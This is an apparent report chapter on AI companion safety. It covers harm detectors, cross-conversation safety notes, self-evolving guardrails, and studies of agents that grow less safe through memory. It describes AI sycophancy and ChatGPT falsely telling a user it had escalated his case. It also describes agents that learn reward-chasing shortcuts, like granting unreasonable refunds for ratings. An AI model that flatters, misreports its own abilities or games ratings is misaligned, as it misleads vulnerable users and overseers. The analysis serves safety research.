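An operator can update some guards without training a model. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, an ordinary language model with written instructions to look for five problems in a companion's replies. Two of them, encouraging over-attachment and reinforcing social isolation, come closer to Dana's situation. When SHIELD detects a problem, it shows the user a warning alongside the reply.

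The researchers sent 100 synthetic messages to five general-purpose models. One of the researchers, who has worked as a psychotherapist, judged 12.9% of the replies concerning. SHIELD caught 59.4% of those, leaving 5.2% of all replies concerning and unflagged, and it wrongly flagged 5.1% of the acceptable ones. Llama Guard 4, used in the same role, caught none of the concerning replies. The study did not test whether a warning changes what a user feels or does, so a flagged reply is not necessarily a problem solved.

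Instructions that defined each problem left 5.2% of replies concerning, while a shorter version that only named the problems left 9.0% but led to about half as many wrong interventions. Staff could switch between the two in minutes, and switch back if users complained.

Each test had only one message and one reply, though. SHIELD's instructions mention isolation, but nobody has shown that it can recognise isolation that develops over twelve weeks.

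### Notes from earlier conversations

Nguyen and colleagues argue that detecting overreliance requires looking at patterns across conversations rather than at single replies. A guard that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't do that, however well it is trained.

In May 2026 OpenAI described *safety summaries*, a ChatGPT safeguard that carries information forward. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and they are separate from the memory that personalises its replies. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but does not say how long. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

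Suppose a user says on Monday that they have been giving away their belongings, and on Thursday asks in a new chat how much of a painkiller is safe to take. The second message is ordinary by itself. If the model has a note about the first message, it can ask how the person is doing before it answers.

OpenAI reports these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
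|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

The figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If they are relative improvements, 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The tests also used conversations written to be difficult. OpenAI had retrained the model to use context more carefully as well, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement.

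In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters because an error in a note could affect several later conversations before the note expires. In everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

None of this would help Dana, since the notes cover only suicide, self-harm and violence. Extending them to overreliance would be a big step, because the software would have to record everyday details, such as her turning down an invitation or being unable to sleep without a chat, including for many people who are fine.

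### When nobody acts on the signal

A safeguard can detect a problem and still do nothing about it. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted about three weeks and ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

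Two months earlier, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released a set of classifiers, automated tests that label features of a conversation. Adler ran some of them on the transcripts. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was special, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its product.

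Adler said the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", as Nolan reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the model's responses to people in distress.

The classifiers reacted strongly to these conversations, but the 85% figure does not show that they would have distinguished Brooks from other users. That would require the same figure for ordinary chats, where a model may also agree with the user most of the time, for example when helping with homework.

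The human part of the system failed more plainly. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks tried to report the problem. ChatGPT told him it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological effect on him. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next was a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He still got no real engagement after sending files of excerpts.

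Fixing that did not require retraining the model. Adler recommends support staff who can recognise a user in crisis, accurate answers from the chatbot about its own abilities, and gentle prompts to end a long chat and start a new one. A developer who spends money on a better detector may gain very little from it if nobody is yet responsible for responding to its alarms.

### Safeguards that write their own checks

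Removing people from the process would avoid delays like that one. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes new safeguards for itself while it works. EVOLVE protects agents that carry out tasks, such as managing files or transferring money, and was not built or tested for companions.

EVOLVE reads the user's request and the actions the agent plans to take. It then goes through four stages:

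1. **Generate.** A language model names the risk, adding a new category if none fits. If a check seems necessary, it writes a short program that returns "true" when the risk is present.
2. **Reuse.** Another step searches the library of earlier programs for a similar one and merges the two.
3. **Audit.** The program runs in an isolated environment, and a model inspects its code for ten known types of security weakness.
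4. **Refine.** If the audit finds a weakness, the model repairs the program and inspects it again, up to three times. A program that still fails is thrown away, and one that passes joins the library.

Finally, a model uses the evidence to classify the agent's plan as safe or unsafe. EVOLVE had the highest F1 score in all 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four language models, at roughly 0.87 to 0.92.

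The audit was necessary because more than 20% of newly written programs had security weaknesses on average, even though the instructions told the model to avoid them. One program, meant to check emails containing genetic data, could write sensitive information into log files. A safeguard that leaks the data it is meant to protect would be especially bad in a companion.

Security researchers also inspected a sample of 120 programs from each benchmark and found weaknesses in 25 to 32 programs per sample before repair and 7 to 10 after. At the post-repair rate, a library of 84 programs, the size EVOLVE reached in one test, would contain about five to seven flawed ones.

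The audit looks for bad code and faulty logic, but it does not measure whether a new check improves decisions across many cases. The published examples mostly search for suspicious word patterns, such as "bypass" followed by "security". Searches like these would have missed the trouble in Dana's conversations, where nearly every message was innocuous.

### How much does the accumulated library help?

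EVOLVE's central claim is that it improves by building on what it has learned, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Yang and colleagues removed the reuse stage, so that EVOLVE wrote each program from scratch, F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Removing the open-ended analysis of each new risk lowered it to 0.64. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from that analysis, which a system with no memory could also do.

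The rise in accuracy during use is also weak evidence of learning. In one run, accuracy climbed from 86.7% to 94.4% as the library grew. But when the researchers put the easy cases first, it started near 100% and then fell. All the orderings they show ended at similar levels, so whether accuracy rises or falls depends heavily on which cases come early.

A better test froze the finished library and gave it to GPT-4o:

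| Set-up | Accuracy | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 62.7% | 91 of 97 |
| GPT-4o with the frozen library | 78.2% | 53 of 97 |

The counts in the last column follow from the reported precision and recall. The library helped a lot, but EVOLVE had built it on the same 252 cases, so the test mostly covers known risks rather than new ones. GPT-4o also had an extra step of risk analysis when it used the library, which may explain part of the gain. Even with the library, GPT-4o flagged more than half of the harmless cases.

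Researchers could settle the question by building the library from half of the cases and testing it on the rest against a version of EVOLVE that starts empty. If the two did equally well, an operator could drop the library and no longer have to audit it.

### Accepting an edit only if results improve

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is also for task-performing agents, but it uses a stricter rule for keeping changes. It edits the text that the agent reads while working, which consists of a safety prompt and a collection of written "skills". One skill, for example, is to treat instructions found on a web page as information, not as orders.

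SafeEvolve runs the agent on a set of tasks and sorts its failures. A language model then proposes an edit to one part of the text. SafeEvolve runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps the edit only if the average score rises by a set margin without reducing safety, success on harmless tasks or the quality of the agent's work. It stores every accepted edit with the evidence for it, so staff can reverse it later. It also retrains the agent's weights to make better use of the skills.

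On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, a lower harmful score is better. The small model Qwen3.5-4B changed as follows:

| Set-up | Harmful score | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 56.45 | 83.09 |
| New skills, same weights | 16.80 | 77.46 |
| New skills and retrained weights | 12.27 | 71.31 |

About 90% of the safety gain came from changing the text. Retraining lowered the harmful score by another 4.5 points, but it also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 6 points. This drop is not inevitable, since the harmless score of a second model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 43.57 to 63.43 while its harmful score more than halved.

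Accumulated experience seems to matter more here than in EVOLVE. The agent with unchanged weights had a harmful score of 30.59 instead of 16.80 when it used only the general skills, whose number did not grow. When the software used all the skills but did not prioritize recent ones, the score was 32.03. The skills learned from specific failures account for roughly a third of the improvement.

The acceptance test compares each version only with the one just before it, so it could still allow update creep.

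The harder problem for companions is choosing a score. SafeEvolve's tasks run in simulated environments where software can check whether the agent did something harmful as soon as the task ends. A companion's operator could get a quick score from simulated conversations like those in *CompanionSafe*, but some harms to real users, such as losing touch with a friend, may take months to appear. Without a reliable score, little would stop a self-evolving companion from keeping bad edits. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), task agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless experience.

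### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an operator has a detector for users who are becoming too attached. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same percentage have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

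Let the detector have a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of affected users, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are affected, and the detector flags 90% of them, or 1,350
- 998,500 are not affected, and it flags 1% of them, or 9,985
- 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms are correct, which is about 12%

The general formula, where *p* is the share of users affected, is:

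share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Nearly nine in ten alarms are false, even though this detector is far better than any guard described above. If it had SHIELD's measured rates, catching 59.4% of concerning cases and correctly passing 94.9% of the rest, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. This comparison is only illustrative, because SHIELD judges a chatbot's replies, not the state of its users. In SHIELD's own test, 63% of alarms were correct because concerning replies were much more common, at 12.9% of the material.

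False alarms matter much more than missed cases in this calculation. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase the share of alarms that are correct from 12% to 57%, while raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase it only to 13%.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain. Georgetown Law (2025) notes that OpenAI does not explain in detail how it identified these conversations. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1% of users or more even if none were affected, so OpenAI must have used a more specific detector or corrected for false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

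Repeated checks can lead to more wrong decisions or fewer, depending on how the operator responds to alarms. If the detector runs every week and its errors are independent, about 41% of unaffected users will trigger at least one false alarm within a year. But if the operator acts only after alarms in two consecutive weeks, the detector will find 81% of affected users and wrongly flag 0.01% of the others in any given pair of weeks. About 92% of the flagged users would then be affected, which is a strong argument for using a person's history.

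In practice, though, errors are correlated. A user who writes violent fiction this week will probably write more next week and set off both alarms. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the users with the best mental health had the largest share of flagged messages, mostly because of role-play. The benefit of waiting for a second alarm is therefore somewhere between zero and the figure above. Waiting is also a bad idea when someone may be suicidal.

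### Matching the response to the certainty

An alarm that is correct 12% of the time can still be useful if the response does little harm to the other 88%. OpenAI already uses several responses of different strength, including reminders to take a break, routing sensitive conversations to a safer model, and showing crisis hotlines. An operator could arrange such measures by how much they intrude:

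| Evidence | Possible response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| One weak sign | The companion asks about friends or plans | Very small |
| Several signs over some weeks | A break reminder, or a safer model for that topic | Some annoyance, or a noticeable change in tone |
| A persistent pattern | A direct conversation about reliance, with an offer of other support | Possible embarrassment or hurt |
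| Explicit signs of suicidal intent | Crisis resources at once, and human review where the operator offers it | Loss of privacy |

The first row might have been enough for Dana. In week 6, the companion could have asked whether she wanted to see Priya another day, which would have done no harm to a user who just had the flu.

Human review is also an imperfect final check. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If all 11,335 weekly alarms went to human reviewers, the reviewers would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who were fine, and would still disagree about many of the rest.

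### The privacy cost

Every method that uses a person's history requires someone to store part of it. A safety summary may record that a user has thought about suicide or about hurting someone, which is among the most sensitive information a company can hold. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether users can see, correct or delete these notes. A false note could affect an innocent person's later conversations. Even an accurate note could do great damage if it leaked.

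Monitoring may also change what people tell a companion. Someone who learns that the software keeps notes about suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them, and the safeguard would lose the information it depends on. How often this happens is unknown.

Operators can reduce the loss of privacy by keeping short notes instead of transcripts, publishing a deletion date, and barring the use of safety notes for advertising or engagement. They can also let users inspect the notes, although a user who wants to avoid help could delete the relevant one. Even with these measures, detecting overreliance conflicts with privacy, because the useful signs are ordinary details of a person's social life.

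Learning from failures also reduces users' privacy if the failures come from real conversations. CompanionGuard avoided this by training only on synthetic conversations, but it caught only about a third of the harmful conversations in CompanionHarm. Training on real ones would probably help it catch more. Some users will agree to share their chat histories, as those who donated them to Nguyen and colleagues did, but users whose conversations went worst may be the least willing.

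## Do systems that learn from their own experience stay safe?

Agents that perform tasks tend to become less safe as they learn from their own experience, even when all of it is harmless. Simple fixes restore only part of the lost safety or make the agent less useful. Nobody has yet tested this in a companion over months of use. But several experiments show that storing a profile of the user makes many models more agreeable, and in a companion that may matter more than a willingness to carry out dangerous instructions.

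### How an agent learns while its weights stay fixed

An agent is a language model that software allows to act, for example by clicking through a website or controlling a simulated household robot. After each task, a model reads the record of what the agent did and how it turned out, then writes a short note. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most relevant notes and places them in the prompt alongside the request:

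output = model(request + notes retrieved for that request)

The model's weights never change, so any change in its behaviour must come from the notes. Some systems write all their notes in advance and then freeze the collection, while others keep adding to it during use.

In one household experiment, a note to the agent contained the innocuous advice to find a desk lamp before trying to turn it on.

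### Harmless notes and harmful tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao and colleagues let seven models build up notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. The web agents learned from 812 ordinary tasks on simulated shops, forums and similar sites. The household agents learned from 269 ordinary chores. These are the unsafe rates with a frozen collection of notes:

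| Model | Web test, before → after | Household test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% → 23% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The web test has only 100 tasks, so Claude's increase amounts to six tasks and could be due to chance. The results are more convincing together, because the unsafe rate rose in all 21 comparisons. These include a third test, with 657 web tasks, where every model's rate rose by between 1.8 and 6.7 points. However, the comparisons are not independent because the models faced the same tasks.

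Agents that kept adding notes became less safe early on and stayed that way. Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent for more than 800 steps, and its unsafe rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. They describe this as continued decline, but three points on 657 test cases is about 20 cases, which could be due to chance. The evidence for a lasting early loss of safety is stronger than the evidence for continued decline.

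### Is it the notes or the longer prompt?

Adding notes also makes the prompt longer, and that alone might change a model's behaviour. To check, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and padded the standing instructions to the same length. They did this with five of the models, using agents that kept adding notes. The averages work out as follows:

| Unsafe rate | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
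|---|---|---|---|
| Web test | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household test | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length therefore explains little or none of the increase. But the padding mostly repeated the instructions, so this control can't show which feature of the notes matters. Adding notes on an unrelated subject, such as the website's history, would help separate the effect of advice about tasks from the effect of any new information.

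Zhao and colleagues think the notes make the agent more inclined to act. Notes from harmless tasks describe how to get things done but not when to stop, because stopping was never necessary. In one example, the agent was asked to turn on a candle and place it in a cabinet. The notes it retrieved included advice to activate key components and break a task into steps, and the agent planned to light the candle and put it in the cabinet.

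Two other results support this explanation. Retrieving more notes at a time raised the unsafe rate further. Three annotators also examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and they attributed most of these cases to advice about carrying out actions. But the annotators could choose from only three causes, two of which were kinds of advice about acting, so their labels are weaker evidence than they seem.

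The third cause was that the notes had corrected the format of the agent's output. This accounted for an average of about 9% of the cases on the web test and 27% on the household test. In those cases, the agent had counted as safe before at least partly because it could not produce a usable plan. Some of the apparent loss of safety on the household test is therefore a gain in competence, although the resulting behaviour is no less dangerous.

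### Storing refusals as well

An agent in real use will receive some harmful requests, so it could also store notes about refusing them. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agent's experience and controlled which kind of note it kept. When the agent stored only successful attempts at the harmful tasks, its unsafe rate kept rising. Storing refusals prevented most of the increase, even when the agent also stored successful attempts. However, it then completed fewer harmless tasks.

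That problem would probably be worse in a companion. If a companion stores a note that it declined to discuss methods of suicide with a user, and retrieves that note whenever the user mentions feeling low, it might start refusing to talk about ordinary sadness. This is an inference, since the experiments involved only websites and household chores.

### When a rewarded shortcut becomes a habit

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *misevolution* for cases where a system's attempts to improve itself have harmful results. The most striking result came from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without those summaries and 54.4% with them.

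The share of requests for which the agent produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The fall in refusals therefore overstates the increase in working harmful code, though that increase is still very large.

A different experiment is closer to what might happen in a companion, because the agent learned from its ratings. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated customers and tested it every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

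This was one run with ten test questions at each check, so the exact timing may mean little. But a sudden change would be a problem for any operator who relies on occasional tests. When the same researchers let models retrain their own weights on tasks they had invented, safety declined gradually instead, which would be easier to notice in time.

The researchers also wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had worked well, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In the medical example, an agent that had succeeded before by reassuring users suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of these tests on average, and never did so without the histories. Because the histories were designed to tempt the models, this result shows that they can follow a bad precedent but doesn't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

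Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered that figure to 51.4%. The same kind of instruction raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, reversing a little over a quarter of the earlier drop. Such an instruction is easy to add, so an operator might as well use it, but it is not enough on its own.

Changes to a system's working steps, as well as its memory, can make it less safe. Shao and colleagues let a system rearrange its own steps to get better at coding. It settled on making three attempts and combining them into one answer, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which was often the most harmful one when the request was harmful.

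### Repairing a system that keeps changing

These experiments mostly measure how safety is lost, and much less is known about how to restore it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found that most work concerns keeping bad information out or blocking it when it comes up. The survey found little evidence on repairing everything that a bad memory has influenced, or on whether a repair holds once the system starts learning again.

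Deleting the original memory may not be enough because other memories can depend on it. In the refund case, the agent might summarise the highly rated conversation as a lesson, then turn the lesson into a general rule about unhappy customers. Deleting the conversation would leave the rule in place. Chen and colleagues point out that one success proves that an attack works, whereas proving recovery requires checking everywhere the influence might reappear.

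The survey also explains that inspecting each memory for harmful content would miss many risks, because a memory can be appropriate where it was formed and become unsafe when the system uses it more widely. The survey distinguishes permission to store a memory from permission to let it affect a later decision, and many systems grant both at once.

A proposed test for lasting damage comes from Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, which sorts the ways safety can weaken or recover over repeated self-made changes. It has five steps:

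1. Save a copy of the system and measure its safety.
2. Give it a controlled bad experience and let it keep learning.
3. Remove the source of that experience, keep everything the system has learned, and test it again.
4. Repair the system.
5. Let it resume learning and check whether the problem returns.

They also suggest running a second copy on the same tasks with learning switched off, so that any difference can be attributed to the learning. The paper only proposes these experiments and reports no results from them.

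### What if the judge changes too?

Self-improving systems often use a language model to judge which changes to keep, and that judge may be revised over time. If it learns from outputs that earlier judges approved, it can become more likely to accept the faults those judges missed.

Suppose a developer tests the first version of a system with the original judge and finds an unsafe rate of 10%. When the sixth version is ready, the newest judge also reports 10%. That looks like stability, until the developer scores both versions with both judges (the figures are invented):

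| Unsafe rate | Original judge | Newest judge |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 10% | 5% |
| Sixth version | 18% | 10% |

Either judge, used consistently, shows the unsafe rate nearly doubling. The developer missed it by comparing the top-left figure with the bottom-right one.

Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of rescoring, with a fixed judge kept for comparison. But the original judge may miss new kinds of failure, so the developer also needs newer tests. When those reveal a problem, the developer should run them on saved earlier versions before blaming the latest change, because the fault may predate it. How independent a judge must be from the system it assesses remains an open question.

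Selecting between updates can also reduce safety, even if the judge stays the same. If two candidate updates have unsafe rates of 10% and 30%, picking one at random gives an average unsafe rate of 20%. A judge that selects only for user satisfaction, and always picks the second, gives 30%. To detect this, a developer would have to keep and test both the rejected and accepted updates.

### What a companion remembers

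A companion with fixed weights and a growing memory has the same basic design as the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested. But an agent's notes describe how to complete tasks, while a companion's describe a person's feelings, preferences and shared history with it. For example, a note that Dana, the invented user from earlier sections, finds dinners tiring contains no instructions.

The explanation that notes encourage action may therefore not apply directly to companions. It could apply if the software also stored lessons about how to treat the user, such as "Dana calms down when I agree with her". Such a lesson would resemble the refund rule, with the user's good mood in place of a good rating. Gong and colleagues list a related danger as an open problem, in which an agent rewarded for trusting a familiar person gradually treats familiarity as permission, but they cite no experiment that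 demonstrates it.

Real users report companions using accurate memories badly. Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters for *Before Bringing It Up*. One was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked if they were okay, because they had been low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder not to have anything cold. In a third case, a role-play character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user, whose fear of thunder it had remembered.

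None of these is dangerous, but in each the model used a memory outside the situation where it made sense. The researchers wrote instructions that make a model check whether a memory is still valid, permitted and useful before using it. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it or ask first. Two language-model judges preferred the resulting replies by 15 and 23 percentage points overall, but showed no clear preference when the replies came from GPT or Claude. No users rated the replies, and the judges' scores varied with which company's model had written them.

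### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

For many models it does, by amounts that vary widely. The best evidence from real users comes from Jain, Park and colleagues' study of 38 students, discussed earlier. It used ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

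Each model answered with no context, with a student's two weeks of chats, or with a short memory profile that software had extracted from those chats:

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
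| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

In the first three rows, the profile has a much larger effect than the chats, although it contains less information. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the chats did not. Jain, Park and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than what the model knows about the user. How accurately a model had read a student's personality made no detectable difference, which supports this view. If they are right, an operator could remove much of the problem by rewriting a sentence in the system prompt.

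By contrast, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who reported the average increase of about 7 points across 14 models mentioned earlier, found that agreement barely changed when they gave a model a different person's profile. This suggests that the profile's content does matter. Both studies may be right, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each test question for a particular synthetic user, so the matching profile was relevant to it, whereas the students' dilemmas were the same for everyone. An experiment that varied the instruction and the profile separately would show how much each contributes.

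*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming result, a median failure rate of 97% among 18 models on tests of sycophancy caused by memory. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, and kept the ones that worked. The result therefore shows that such combinations are easy to find and affect nearly every model, but it gives little indication of how often they arise by accident.

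The same benchmark includes 100 cases in which the model should use its memory, so that a model can't score well by always ignoring it. Success on those cases was only weakly related to failure on the others, which suggests that a companion could remember a user well without deferring to them.

A companion might also agree with a user's false memories of their shared history. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests of whether a model goes along with memories that aren't in its store. If a user wrongly recalls that the companion once promised never to mention a certain friend, an agreeable model might confirm it. The software could then save the promise as a fact, which would affect later conversations. These last two steps are speculation, but nothing in the usual design of a companion's memory would prevent them.

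Personalisation doesn't always make models more sycophantic. GPT-5.1 showed no clear change in one study, and Claude 4.6 Opus barely changed in the other. But both models are old by late 2026, and these results don't show how their successors behave in a companion app with a warm persona and a year of memories.

### From one profile to a year of memories

All of these experiments compare a model with and without memory at a single point, so none shows agreement growing as the memory grows. We can only infer that a companion could agree with a user, store the user's view as an established fact, and then agree more readily the next time. Any resulting harm is also an inference. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory did not change most outcomes for users.

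By week 12, the memory might contain notes that Priya is tiring, that Dana prefers evenings at home, and that Priya understands her less well. All three would accurately record what Dana had said. An operator could send Dana's latest message to the same model three times: with an empty memory, with her full memory, and with only the notes about Priya removed. If the companion encouraged her to answer Priya in every case except the one with the full memory, the notes about Priya would be the likely cause.

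## Can a companion safely learn from its users' reactions?

Users' reactions can help a developer find a companion's faults, but training a companion to earn more approval is risky. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days, partly because of this kind of training. Better tests might have caught that update before release. A harder problem is that a companion can change what its user wants, and the user may then sincerely approve of the result.

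### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which many people used for personal advice. OpenAI released a new version over 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes intended, among other things, to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

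A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can be enough to favor flattery over frankness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 8 on the main reward and 3 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 7.0 to 6.6. At 30%, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.5. Staff had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

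The combined model also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

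The user trial's data on ratings, preferences and usage were a poor check on this update, which had trained the model partly on ratings. A model that had learned to please people too much would probably do well in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a fuller account in May, it added that personality problems could now block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an early trial, give more weight to hands-on testers, and announce even subtle updates.

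The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was giving the results of automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment.

### Have the changes held?

Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o did not solve the problem, though later models seem to flatter less. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said "the last couple" of updates were too sycophantic, so the trouble may have started before 24 April. Allan Brooks, whose delusional conversation with ChatGPT came up earlier, was talking to it in May, after the rollback.

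OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having reversed an earlier attempt after users complained, according to Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026). By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the model.

That count comes from Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which also reports improvements in newer models. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. A team from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

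In long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of replies, up from 86% for an earlier model. Even with a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure grows as a conversation gets longer.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the free version of GPT-6, partly to reduce "excessively flattering" language, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general had sued the company, alleging that it hid features that make ChatGPT flatter people to keep them on the platform.

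The remaining flattery may be harder to notice. For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then said the opposite in a new chat. The replies opened with "I agree with part of that" and "Broadly, yes", and both then added qualifications. This was only one person's informal test.

These reports describe how the models behave. They don't show how much weight OpenAI now gives to users' ratings in training.

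### How much flattery comes from ratings?

Removing ratings from training would not necessarily produce a frank companion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved version of several fully open models. The sycophancy appeared to arise mainly while the models were learning from general text and example replies, before training on people's preferences began. The paper also objects that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers to users.

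Earlier evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy comes from initial training or from ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one research group found sycophancy in models with only the initial training, but the result did not replicate on OpenAI's models. It also cites work showing that preference datasets reward replies that protect the user's self-image. Both explanations could be right if models start with a tendency to agree and ratings strengthen it. OpenAI's account fits this, since the update made an existing product noticeably more sycophantic.

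Ratings from real users give a more direct reason for caution. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those that could distort their beliefs, values or actions.

The approval rate was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was much lower when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written. These users often regretted what they had done. So users seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, but may give higher ones when they don't. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

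### Whose approval should count?

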